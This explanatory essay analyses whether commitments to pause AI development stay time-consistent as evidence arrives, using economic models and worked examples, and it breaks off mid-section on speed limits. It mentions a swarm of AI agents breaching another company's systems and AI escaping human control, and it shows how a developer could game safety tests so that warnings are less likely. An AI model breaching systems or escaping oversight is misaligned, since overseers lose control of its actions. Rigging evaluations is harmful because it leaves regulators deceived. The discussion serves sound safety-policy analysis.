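# Commitments to pause or stop AI development, and whether they hold as information changes

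## What it means for a promise to stop to hold

A commitment to pause or stop AI development is a promise to halt work on more powerful AI if later evidence shows that continuing would be too dangerous. Some AI companies have written such promises into their safety policies, and researchers, company heads and company employees have asked governments to go further. The promise comes from whichever governing body has the power to halt development, such as a company board, regulator, government or treaty organisation. The promise holds if that body does halt when a later test shows danger, and whether it does depends largely on what the body wants by then.

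In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that building AI safely is possible, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". There is no particular reason to think this promise insincere, but Amodei named no test or date, and the promise depends on what the company itself believes. It also doesn't settle what Anthropic's leaders would want once they held that belief, when they would still have investors, customers and competitors.

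Three main instruments can make the promise more definite. In a conditional pause commitment, a developer (the firm or programme that builds the AI) promises to pause if a stated condition is met, such as a dangerous capability without matching safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on such commitments and found that most had no clear, binding one. A compute threshold is an amount of computation, usually a count of training operations, above which a duty or a halt applies. Under regulatory review, an authority decides case by case whether to allow, delay or forbid development or release. Amodei called for something close to this in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

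### Will the planner obey the plan?

The economist R. H. Strotz (1955) studied the underlying question in terms of household spending in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. In his example, a person has a fixed stock to consume over some years and chooses the plan that looks best today. Strotz concluded that a person who is free to reconsider will generally not follow the plan, even if their tastes and means turn out just as they foresaw. This is because of how people discount, meaning how much less weight they give a benefit because it lies in the future.

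Let λ(d) be the weight a person gives to a benefit d years away. In 1956, the person divides spending between 1957 and 1958 by comparing λ(1) with λ(2). In 1957, those years are zero and one year away, so the person compares λ(0) with λ(1). If λ(0)/λ(1) differs from λ(1)/λ(2), the person wants a different division in 1957 than in 1956, although no fact has changed. The ratios agree at every date only if λ(d) = k^d for some constant k, so that each year of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion. Strotz called this the harmony case. Weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 fit it, but weights of 1, 0.45 and 0.405 do not, because the first year of delay cuts the weight by more than half and the second by only a tenth.

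A plan is time-consistent if the body that made it still wants to follow it at every later date, with nothing forcing it to. In the harmony case, a person's best plan has this property. In other cases, Strotz argued, a person who foresees wanting to abandon the plan has two strategies. The first is to precommit, by removing the options to depart from the plan or arranging a penalty for using them. This is commitment in the strict sense, and Strotz's paper takes its epigraph from an example in the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus asks his crew to bind him and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The second strategy, which Strotz called consistent planning, is to choose the best plan among those the person will actually follow. A body that cannot bind itself should do the same and promise only what it will later want to do.

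Strotz argued that people don't bind themselves more often because they are uncertain what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they give something up to keep their options open. This uncertainty matters more for an AI pause than for Strotz's own examples, which included Christmas savings clubs. A governing body wants the promise because it does not yet know how dangerous the technology is, and it will hesitate to bind itself for the same reason.

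### What new information does by itself

If a single decision-maker has stable aims and a constant discount rate, learning does not by itself undo its promises, even when it changes the view of the world on which they were based.

In this example, a body decides whether developers can scale up a technology. Scaling up yields 10 per period if the technology is safe and −30 if it is dangerous, and stopping yields 0. At the start, the chance of danger is 20 percent. After one period, a test gives either a warning or an all-clear, and it is right 80 percent of the time whether the technology is safe or dangerous. The body values a payoff in the next period at 0.9 times the same payoff now.

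Out of 100 such technologies, 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 16 of them. The other 80 are safe, but the test wrongly flags 16 of those. The chance of danger after a warning is therefore 50 percent, and going ahead for the next period has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10.

| Test result | How often | Chance of danger | Value of going ahead | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
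| Warning | 32% | 50% | −10 | 0 |
| All-clear | 68% | about 6% | about +7.6 | 0 |

So the best plan is to stop after a warning and go ahead after an all-clear. (Whether the body should scale up at all before the test reports is a separate matter, which turns on the value of waiting for evidence.) Seen from the start, the part of the plan that follows the test is worth

0.9 × (0.32 × A + 0.68 × B),

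where A is the value of whatever the body does after a warning and B the value of whatever it does after an all-clear. The choice after a warning enters only through A. Whichever choice makes A largest on the day also made it largest at the start. The warning does change what the body does, but the body had already decided to do exactly that if a warning came. A more accurate test, or ten tests in a row, would change the numbers and leave the argument standing.

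This is why Kydland and Prescott could treat uncertainty as a side issue in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the paper that brought the problem to the centre of economic policy. They handled uncertainty by defining each decision as a function of what the decision-maker will have observed by then, as in "halt if the test gives a warning".

Evidence alone is sometimes enough to motivate a pause. In July 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

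The result can fail for a regulator who wants a policy that performs well even in the worst case. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies such a regulator, facing an AI firm that may know more than the regulator does. The paper calls a policy time-consistent if, after every possible history, no replacement would do at least as well against every kind of firm and better against some. A policy can fail this test if the regulator chose it to guard against one kind of firm and later rules that kind out, because the policy may then have no advantage over some replacement. A body that weighs every possibility by its probability, as in the numerical example, avoids this problem because it has already counted the chance of ruling that kind of firm out.

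A good plan may break because other people act in expectation of the decision, the deciding body's own aims change, a rival changes the alternatives, or interested parties shape the evidence.

### Others act on what they expect

Kydland and Prescott describe a hypothetical flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. If people do build houses there, the government will want to protect them with dams and levees, even though these are expensive. If people could rely on the government to refuse, nobody would move in and the problem would never arise. But people can work out that the government will protect them once they and their neighbours have built, so they build, and the army engineers put up the levees. The government would have done better to pass a law against building on the plain.

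Before this argument, as Fischer (1988) recalled, discretion seemed to dominate rules: if a policy was a good one, a policymaker with a free hand could always adopt it. Kydland and Prescott showed what that reasoning leaves out. Let π₂ be the policy in a second period and x₁ what private parties do in the first. A policymaker who decides in the second period takes x₁ as given, because it has already happened, and picks the π₂ that does most for the social objective S. A policymaker who could fix π₂ in advance would also count the effect of π₂ on x₁, since people look ahead. The advance calculation contains the extra term

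(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (total effect of x₁ on S),

and the later calculation omits it. The two agree only if expectations about later policy do not move earlier behaviour, or if that behaviour makes no difference to S.

This problem can arise even under a good government. Stokey (2003) observed in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that citizens have obvious grounds for complaint under a greedy despot, but Kydland and Prescott found the problem even in a society of identical households. It can also arise without short-sightedness, because a later policymaker who takes the whole future into account still cannot influence the past.

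For AI, x₁ is the investment that firms make before the test in data centres, supply contracts and hiring. Suppose that by the time of the warning they have invested so much that stopping is now worth −12, while going ahead is worth −10. The body goes ahead, which is the correct choice given the investment already made. It would do the same whenever stopping is worth less than −10.

Now suppose six firms can foresee this, and each can build a data centre that earns 0.5 if development continues and loses 2 if a halt strands it. A firm that expects the body to halt after a warning sees a 32 percent chance of losing 2, so building is worth 0.68 × 0.5 − 0.32 × 2 = −0.3, and it does not build. A firm that expects no halt builds, because it expects a certain gain of 0.5. Either expectation is self-fulfilling if all the firms share it. If all six build, a halt would cost 12, so the body will not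 order one. If none builds, a halt costs nothing, so the body will order one after a warning. A firm cannot protect itself by building alone, because its loss of 2 is far too small to stop the body from ordering a halt, so it needs the others to build too.

When everyone builds, the body goes ahead at −10 in the 32 percent of cases where it would otherwise have stopped at 0. That is an average loss of 3.2 at the time of the test, or about 2.9 in today's terms. The test still works, but its result no longer changes what the body does.

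How closely AI resembles the flood plain depends on which investments would lose their value in a halt. A data centre built for training new models can also run existing ones, so a halt on more powerful AI need not leave it idle, and stopping may cost much less than the sum invested. Loans and share prices that assume ever stronger models are probably harder to protect. Kydland and Prescott's argument still applies if firms predict policy imperfectly, as long as they have some idea of how the policymaker will respond.

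Kydland and Prescott recommended rules simple enough that everyone can see a departure, and procedures that make the rules slow to change. They suggested, for example, a two-year delay before any new monetary or fiscal rule takes effect. Such a delay looks like a poor fit for a body that wants to respond to next year's test, unless the rule already includes the response. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule may prescribe the same action in all circumstances ("no flood relief, period") or set different responses to different circumstances in advance. A promise to halt on a warning is a rule of the second kind, so a body bound by it can still respond to evidence.

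Others want a fixed limit because they worry that a warning will come too late, even if every government keeps its word. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes conservative limits now, on the ground that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities.

### The body's own aims change

Impatience can reverse a plan without outside interference. If the gain of 10 from going ahead arrives at once and a harm of 40 arrives one period later, the undiscounted total is −30, as before. After a warning, the expected harm is 20. A body that multiplies values by 0.9 for each period of delay values going ahead at 0.9 × 10 − 0.81 × 20 = −7.2 one period in advance, and at 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −8 on the day itself. Both values are negative, so this body plans to stop and keeps to its plan.

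If the body's weights are instead 1, 0.45 and 0.405, going ahead is worth 0.45 × 10 − 0.405 × 20 = −3.6 one period in advance, so this body also plans to stop and may sincerely say so. On the day, going ahead is worth 10 − 0.45 × 20 = +1, because the gain is now immediate and counts in full. The body therefore goes ahead, even though it has learnt nothing unexpected.

Strotz thought most people are born with this kind of discounting and learn to behave more evenly. It is less clear whether boards and governments learn this, partly because their members change. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest always controls the income from an estate and is always the next to die. This comparison fits institutions better than individuals. In the numerical example, a successor who gives the harm less than a third of the weight their predecessor gave it will want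 to go ahead after a warning, because the expected loss is then smaller than the expected gain.

AI companies can change their aims quickly. On one Saturday in September 2026, the four largest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Even if they were sincere, this is little evidence of what their position will be a year later. Days after the announcements, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI were also heading for very large share offerings, although OpenAI said it would not go public that year. A share offering brings in owners who took no part in the earlier promise and who may have bought shares because they expected growth.

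A change of aims and a change in others' behaviour can also reinforce each other. Kydland and Prescott pointed out that a new administration immediately changes what people expect of future policy. Firms that expect the next government to be friendlier can start building under the current one.

### Rivals and the control of evidence

The numerical example values stopping at 0, which assumes that the danger stops when the body stops. If a less careful rival carries on and the body expects to lose 15 from that, stopping is worth −15 and going ahead at −10 becomes the better choice, even though the body's aims and its view of the technology have not changed. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies described this difficulty. They wanted industry and governments to have the option of buying time, and wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not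 to slow down alone. The pressure does not always favour racing, though. As Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, argues in an essay on restraining AI development, a party may prefer to go slowly provided that the other does too.

A promise can also fail when the body that made it does everything it said it would. If the body promised to halt on a warning, someone who controls the test and has an interest in going ahead can make a warning less likely. Suppose the developer runs the test in the example five times, independently, and reports a warning only if all five runs give one. A dangerous technology passes a single run 20 percent of the time, but it passes this procedure 67 percent of the time, because the chance that all five runs give a warning is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33 percent. When no warning is reported, the body goes ahead in good faith.

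Partly to address this problem, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed embedded evaluators: outside experts with ongoing, employee-like access to a company, who verify that it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own in September. Such evaluators make it harder to hide a warning, but they do not change what the body will want to do once it has seen one, because the pressures from stranded data centres and an impatient board remain.

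### A broken promise and a justified change of mind

An organization that goes ahead with AI development after a warning may have broken its promise to stop or sensibly changed its mind, and the outward act is the same in both cases.

A reasonable way to judge whether a promise has stopped holding is to ask whether the body would have written in an exception for the later circumstances if they had been described to it in full on the day it made the promise. Suppose a second test, independent of the first and just as accurate, gives an all-clear. The chance of danger falls from 50 percent back to 20 percent, and going ahead is worth +2 again. The body would have written an exception for that. It would have refused one for heavy investment in data centres, because firms that read it would have invested heavily. Going ahead after the second test is therefore a justified change of mind, while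 going ahead because of the investment breaks the promise, even though the body does what is best for it at the time in both cases.

Many bodies would accept an exception to a promise to stop if a rival refuses to stop. A body that writes this exception into its promise can use it later without breaking the promise. But if it left the exception out on purpose, to reassure others that it would stop whatever its rivals did, it cannot claim the exception later.

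Changes of aims are harder still to judge. A newly elected government may have every right to reverse its predecessor's policy, and the predecessor's refusal to allow an exception does not obviously settle the matter. Strotz found the same problem in individuals and doubted that it had a neutral solution, because when today's self and tomorrow's self disagree, appealing to what "the person" wants does not settle which self should prevail. Time-consistency can show when a plan will survive without force, but not whose plan should survive.

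In the September essay, Amodei held that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones, but that it makes sense now because current models can. This change of position passes the test because it rests on a fact about the models that someone who held the earlier view could have named in 2023 as grounds for revising it. A company that wants to go ahead after a warning will usually be able to find some new fact to cite too, so the evidence that would count should be written down in advance.

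That record should also leave room for evidence against restraint. Carlsmith supports building the means to restrain AI, but he asks other supporters to admit that further learning could make the case against the available forms of restraint stronger than the case for them, even while a significant risk remains. A careful body could hardly make a promise under which every such revision counted as a betrayal.

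### Promises to restart

A body that pauses usually promises to stop when the evidence turns bad and to resume when it improves. The promise to resume can fail too. In the earlier example, the body halted on a warning and then received a favourable second test. Going ahead is worth +2. If resuming carries a penalty of 3, because teams have scattered or nobody in office wants to answer for a later accident, the body stays stopped, even though it promised to resume and its evidence is now as good as it was at the start.

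*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the two promises together, as a ceiling on risk and a deadline for reaching later stages of development. A pause has to begin before risk exceeds the ceiling and last long enough for safety research to bring every later risk below it. Each month of pause also delays every later milestone by a month, so the pause must not last longer than the developer's lead allows. A pause of length δ therefore works only if δ_c ≤ δ ≤ L, where δ_c is the shortest pause that makes resumption safe enough and L is the available lead. If δ_c exceeds L, no pause of this type keeps both promises, and the body will have to break one even if it intended to keep both.

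An unreliable promise to restart can undermine the decision to stop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading AI power that deters its rival from secretly breaking a joint pause by threatening to resume development itself. In one scenario, cooperating through a 36-month pause carries a risk of 2.3 percent, while racing from the start carries a risk of 80 percent. The leader would therefore rather keep waiting even if the rival broke the pause, so its threat is empty and no amount of monitoring can deter the rival. As safety research advances, a race becomes less deadly, and from month 6.1 the leader would carry out its threat. At the model's baseline monitoring cost, the agreement can then sustain itself until month 10.4.

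These dates depend heavily on the assumed danger. If a race carries a lower risk of 28 percent, the threat to restart is credible from the first day. But cooperation is also worth less, and at the same monitoring cost the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. Halving that cost extends it to month 5.3.

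## When pausing to learn is worth its cost

A promise to stop if a test gives a warning doesn't settle what the body should do before the result arrives. In the numerical example, going ahead has a positive expected value from the start, so waiting gives up some of that value. Economists call this an optimal stopping problem, in which someone must choose when to take a hard-to-reverse step while information about it is still arriving. Suppose for now that the body can bind itself to do after the test whatever it promised beforehand.

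### What a pause costs and what it buys

In a model with two periods, nobody can scale the technology down once developers have scaled it up. The test results arrive at the end of the first period, whether or not anyone has scaled up.

If the body scales up at once, the test result comes too late to matter. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 in the first period and 2 again in the second. With a discount factor of 0.9 on the second period, the plan is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8.

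If the body waits and obeys the test, it gets nothing in the first period. Out of 100 technologies, the test then clears 64 safe ones and 4 dangerous ones. Going ahead with those 68 yields 64 × 10 − 4 × 30 = 520, and stopping the other 32 yields 0, so the average is 5.2 per technology. At the start, this plan is worth 0.9 × 5.2 = 4.68.

If the body waits and then goes ahead even after a warning, it gets the original average of 2 one period late, which is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

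By pausing, the body gives up a payoff of 2 in the first period. Obeying a warning is worth 0.9 × 0.32 × 10 = 2.88, because in 32 percent of cases the body avoids an expected loss of 10. This option value of waiting exceeds the lost payoff by 0.88. A body that is going to ignore the warning gives up the 2 without gaining the 2.88, so it would do better not to pause.

Most bodies are somewhere in between. If the body will obey a warning with probability q, the pause is worth 1.8 + 2.88q, which is more than 3.8 only if q is above 69 percent. With this test, a body that gives itself an even chance of obeying should scale up at once. A better test lowers this threshold. If the test were never wrong, waiting and obeying it would be worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2, and the pause would be worthwhile if q was above 37 percent. Even then, a body less likely than that to obey would do better not to pause,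 which is uncomfortable for anyone who campaigns for a pause without settling what happens afterwards. However, a pause can be worthwhile even if the body ignores every warning, provided that safety work during the pause makes the technology less dangerous. In the example, the work would have to cut the chance of danger from 20 percent to about 14 percent.

Irreversibility matters just as much. If developers could undo the scaling without loss, the body should scale up at once, collect 2, and then act on the test result, for a total of 2 + 4.68 = 6.68. Waiting is better only if the scaling has more than a 69 percent chance of being irreversible. The figure is the same as before because both cases involve the same loss, which occurs when the technology runs despite a warning.

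### The cutoff

In a problem like this, the body should usually go ahead only if it believes the chance of danger, p, is below some cutoff. With no test to wait for, it should go ahead when 10(1 − p) exceeds 30p, which means when p is below 25 percent.

The prospect of a test makes the body more cautious. If p is the probability that the technology is dangerous, scaling up at once is worth 1.9 × (10 − 40p). The test clears 80 percent of safe technologies and 20 percent of dangerous ones, so waiting for it and obeying the result is worth 0.9 × (8 − 14p). The two are equal when p is about 18.6 percent. Below that, the body should scale up at once. Between 18.6 and 57 percent, it should wait for the test. Above 57 percent, it should halt outright, because even an all-clear would leave the danger too high.

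The example starts at 20 percent, just inside the range where waiting is best, so a body that thought the danger was 18 percent should not pause. In practice, a body will rarely know the danger that precisely, and reasonable people who agree about everything else could place it on opposite sides of the cutoff.

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become.

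Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but every quiet year makes it less likely. If μ is the believed chance that one is coming and λ is the hazard (the chance per year that it strikes, if it is coming at all), then during quiet times

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds μ × λ × η × (the discounted loss from being stuck), where η is the chance of being stuck. Each sector therefore has its own cutoff, which is lower where the possible damage is greater.

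In an illustrative example, Acemoglu and Lensman start μ, the chance of disaster, at 20 percent and set λ at 5 percent a year and η at one half. Damage ranges from one to five times what a sector produces. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. By their formula, even the least harmful sectors should wait about 18 years, until the chance of disaster has fallen to 9 percent, and the most harmful should wait until it has fallen to about 3 percent.

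If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years, although the first sectors should start sooner. A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. It does more damage in sectors that cannot stop using it, and fast growth puts most of its value in the distant future, so a delay of a few years sacrifices little by comparison. This result holds only if the damage exceeds the benefits. In sectors where the damage is small, faster growth should speed up adoption.

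In this model, the body holds back at the beginning, before any bad sign, and relaxes as time passes. It can't wait until the disaster to decide, because by then half of the sectors that have switched to the technology are stuck with it, and the firms that can switch back will do so anyway. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that a tax due only after a disaster may not be credible, since by then it no longer changes what firms do. They suggest taxing use beforehand, or barring the most harmful sectors from the technology until a set date.

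The long timescales come from assumptions that Acemoglu and Lensman treat with caution. In their model, twenty years without a disaster lower the estimated chance of one only from 20 percent to about 8. A body with a good test would learn faster and could let sectors adopt the technology sooner. The model also concerns the use of a technology that keeps improving regardless, so it is a better guide to deployment than to whether anyone should train a more powerful system.

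### Learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2025) shows in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that this assumption matters. If regulators learn about harms only by seeing AI in real use, they learn nothing by delaying, and there is generally a case for faster adoption, so that harms come to light sooner. The case is stronger if adoption is reversible. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of this argument from Economic Policy, gives as examples the costs of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers, all of which are hard to assess in a laboratory.

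The numerical example shows the same reversal. If the test gives results only after someone scales up the technology, a pause produces none. Waiting is then worth at most 1.8, and scaling up immediately is worth 3.8.

But the body could also scale up by a tenth. That tenth yields 0.2 now and 0.18 in the next period, whatever the test shows. The body holds back the other nine tenths until the result arrives and then acts on it, which is worth 0.9 × 4.68 = 4.21. The total is 4.59, nearly as good as waiting for a test that has no downside. So the need to learn from use supports a limited trial, followed by a real willingness to halt, much more strongly than it supports releasing the technology everywhere.

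Gans's argument assumes that a small trial reveals as much as a large one. Koh and Sanguanmoo, whose adaptive speed limit caps how far developers can scale up by each date, allow for side effects that appear only after enough time at a large enough scale. Some harms also have no useful early examples. Schools can try out AI tutors and withdraw them if pupils learn less, but if the danger is that a system escapes human control, the first clear example may come too late for anyone to respond. Gans's argument is convincing for harms that build gradually and can be seen while there is still time to act.

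When people learn about a technology's harms by using it, the decision to stop comes after adoption has begun. A promise to stop must then hold even though firms have invested and customers depend on the technology. Learning by use therefore makes an early halt less valuable and a binding promise more valuable.

### How much risk growth is worth

Both models deal with a danger that society does not yet understand. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks when society should stop even if it knows the danger exactly.

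In the simplest version, AI raises consumption per person by a rate g for each year that society runs it, and carries a hazard δ of human extinction. Running it for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT) and leaves a chance of e^(−δT) that humanity survives. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Society should continue as long as

δ × v ≤ g,

which means as long as the expected loss of life is no greater than the gain from growth. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. If AI brings growth of 10 percent a year, society should accept a hazard of up to 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. At 2 percent it should stop immediately.

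At 1 percent it should continue until v reaches 10. Because richer people have more to lose by dying and gain less from an extra dollar, v rises with consumption. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Risk aversion γ | Years of running AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
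| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With γ = 1, a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth accepting. With γ = 2, it is better to stop within five years. Jones calls the hazard figures made up and offers the model as a way to see which forces matter. Doubling the annual risk of extinction from 1 percent to 2 percent moves the stopping date from 40 years away to today, and no existing test can distinguish between those two levels of risk.

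In Jones's model, society stops once it is rich enough that further growth no longer justifies the risk, even if it has received no bad news. It could write that rule down today. If it later learnt that the hazard was 2 percent, it should stop immediately. The discount rate and the size of the population cancel out of the rule, so a later government that was merely less patient would keep to the same stopping point. They cancel partly because Jones compresses all of the growth and risk into a single moment, which also means that the model's dates can be read only loosely as dates. A later government with a different γ would choose a different stopping point, as would a poorer country, where v is lower and the gamble looks better.

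For γ of 2 or more, even unlimited consumption would not justify much risk, because consumption can only make a life so good. Jones finds one important exception, which is when AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives. The benefit and the risk are then both measured in lives, so it may be worth accepting a large risk.

### Safety progress and the length of a delay

Bostrom (2026) models that exception in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the model, launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, either kills everyone or ends most disease and ageing. The average person has 40 years left to live without it and would have about 1,400 after a successful launch. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a launch would raise life expectancy even if the risk of killing everyone were as high as 97 percent, because (1 − 0.97) × 1,400 is about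 42.

The more useful version allows for delay. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death before launch (1/40), m₁ the yearly chance after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk of the launch. Waiting a little longer lowers that risk, but some people die in the meantime who would have lived to see a success. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

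(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The best plan is to launch as soon as the risk reaches this cutoff. The results below assume that the risk starts at 50 percent.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1 year |

The best delay is short when safety research progresses either very slowly or very fast. If research reduces the risk by only 1 percent a year, waiting adds too little safety to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. The cutoff for launching is then a risk of 69 percent, and the risk is already below it. If research reduces the risk by 90 percent a year, it is worth waiting for a very safe launch, but the wait is short because the risk falls so fast. The best delay is longest at rates in between, where each year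 of research still makes a useful difference and many years of it are needed.

The best delay also depends on other assumptions. With a 10 percent yearly fall, discounting the future at 3 percent a year lengthens it from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the centuries of extra life then count for less. If life after a launch is also twice as good, the delay drops to 6.7 years.

In the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the best plan today is to wait three years, the best plan next year will be to wait two, because the cutoff stays the same and a year of research brings the risk closer to it. The plan is therefore time-consistent, which addresses one reader's worry that the best plan might always be to wait three more years and the launch would never come. Bostrom does see a danger of endless postponement outside the model, if decision-makers are always reluctant on the day itself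 or if each new generation is young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. He thinks this danger would be most serious under a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

### Whose lives count

All of these dates assume a person-affecting view, which here means that only people alive now count. On this view, human extinction is bad because eight billion people would die, and the loss of later generations doesn't make it worse.

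The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that this poorly describes even what living people want, because they want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but replied that concern for their children favours waiting while concern for their ageing parents favours haste. He left people's wish for the world not to end to a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he has not yet written. Kulveit also objected to Bostrom's comparison of a launch to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because patients decide for themselves whether to have it. Bostrom answered that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it.

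The commenter habryka argued that the person-affecting premise determines the answer in advance, and that it would have recommended that any earlier generation risk the whole human future for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view overall, but considers it one part of a more plausible view and worth studying separately. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people, and spend far more on current comforts than on nuclear waste or the climate. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

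Habryka has the stronger argument in this last exchange, and it makes a large difference to the results. Another commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19 percent to about 6 percent.

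A planner who cared only about humanity's survival would wait even longer. Suppose that other dangers carry a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction, and that a successful launch would remove them. Replacing the yearly chance of death with that figure gives a cutoff of about 0.9 percent. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and again falls by a tenth each year, it takes about 38 years to reach that cutoff. Bostrom's formula works just as well without the person-affecting premise, which only increases the harm attributed to waiting.

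### Pausing late

Bostrom advises moving quickly until a system is ready to launch, and being prepared to pause before launching it. During a pause, researchers can study the system itself instead of guessing from weaker ones, and can use it to help with safety work. He expects this work to progress fastest at the start of the pause and then slow down.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first three or four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the following five years and 2 percent after that. If the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years. If it starts at 80 percent or more, the best pause is 6.3 years. Both pauses end exactly when progress slows, because slower progress raises the cutoff. In the simple formula, when the yearly rate falls from 25 to 5 percent, the cutoff rises from about 8 percent to 32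 percent. A system that starts at 50 percent would therefore be launched at a risk of about 26 percent, which few people would call safe. Bostrom chose the rates for illustration, and how productive safety research would be during such a pause is an open question.

Bostrom then adds safety tests to the model. The body no longer knows the starting risk, and it runs a new test each time research has cut the risk by a fifth. The best plan is now to launch after good results and wait after bad ones, which works better than any fixed launch date. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average delay from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In a scenario with faster progress in the later years, testing shortens the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. He notes that the tests help only if decision-makers let the results change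 what they do, which the two-period example also showed.

A late pause also avoids a risk of early ones. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too soon, people may conclude that it was pointless and be less willing to pause when it would help. But a promise to pause late is the hardest to keep. By the time a system is ready to launch, firms have built their data centres and investors expect a return. In the earlier example, such investment was enough to make the body go ahead despite a warning. If everyone can foresee this, the pause is the kind worth 1.8, and the body would have done better to skip it. A body that means to pause late therefore has to bind itself before the investment is made, to a rule that bases the length of the pause on the test results.

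## A speed limit that needs no binding promise

A regulator doesn't need a binding promise if it picks a rule that it will still want to apply when the evidence arrives. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo look for such a rule in a harder setting than the numerical example so far. The technology is now developed by a firm that knows more than the regulator and has more reason to go ahead. Their answer is a cap on scale that the regulator raises as it learns. The result relies on a regulator whose aims never change and a firm that cannot break the cap.

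### A regulator and a better-informed firm

At each date the firm chooses a scale l, which could be the size of an AI system or the number of people using it. The firm can raise l or leave it alone, but never lower it. The technology is either safe, in which case a larger l benefits society more, or dangerous, in which case a larger l does more harm. At the start neither side knows which.

The regulator and the firm both learn from what happens as the firm scales up, and from evidence that arrives over time at a fixed scale. The two kinds of evidence can interact, because a later finding may change the meaning of an earlier trial. The firm sees everything the regulator sees, and it may also run its own tests or get the same results sooner. The regulator doesn't know what else the firm might learn and doesn't try to assign probabilities to it.

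The firm's interests also differ from society's. If society gets a payoff v, the firm gets g(v), where g is increasing and convex and g(0) = 0. Because g is convex, the firm weighs gains relative to losses at least as heavily as society does. The assumption covers a firm that bears only part of the harm and one that captures an outsized share of the benefit.

In the numerical example, suppose the firm gets the full 10 if the technology is safe but counts the harm as 6 instead of 30, because other people bear the rest. Going ahead is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8 to the firm in each period, and scaling up at once is worth 6.8 + 0.9 × 6.8 = 12.92. Even after a warning, going ahead is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. Since neither test result would stop the firm, it gains nothing by waiting for one. Without regulation it scales up at once, and society gets 3.8.

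### How the regulator sets the cap

The regulator begins by working out what it would do if it ran the technology itself, with only its own evidence. This is the stopping problem of the previous section with more dates and more scales. The regulator looks for a path l₁ ≤ l₂ ≤ … ≤ l_T that maximises the expected value of

V₁(l₁) + β × V₂(l₂) + … + β^(T−1) × V_T(l_T),

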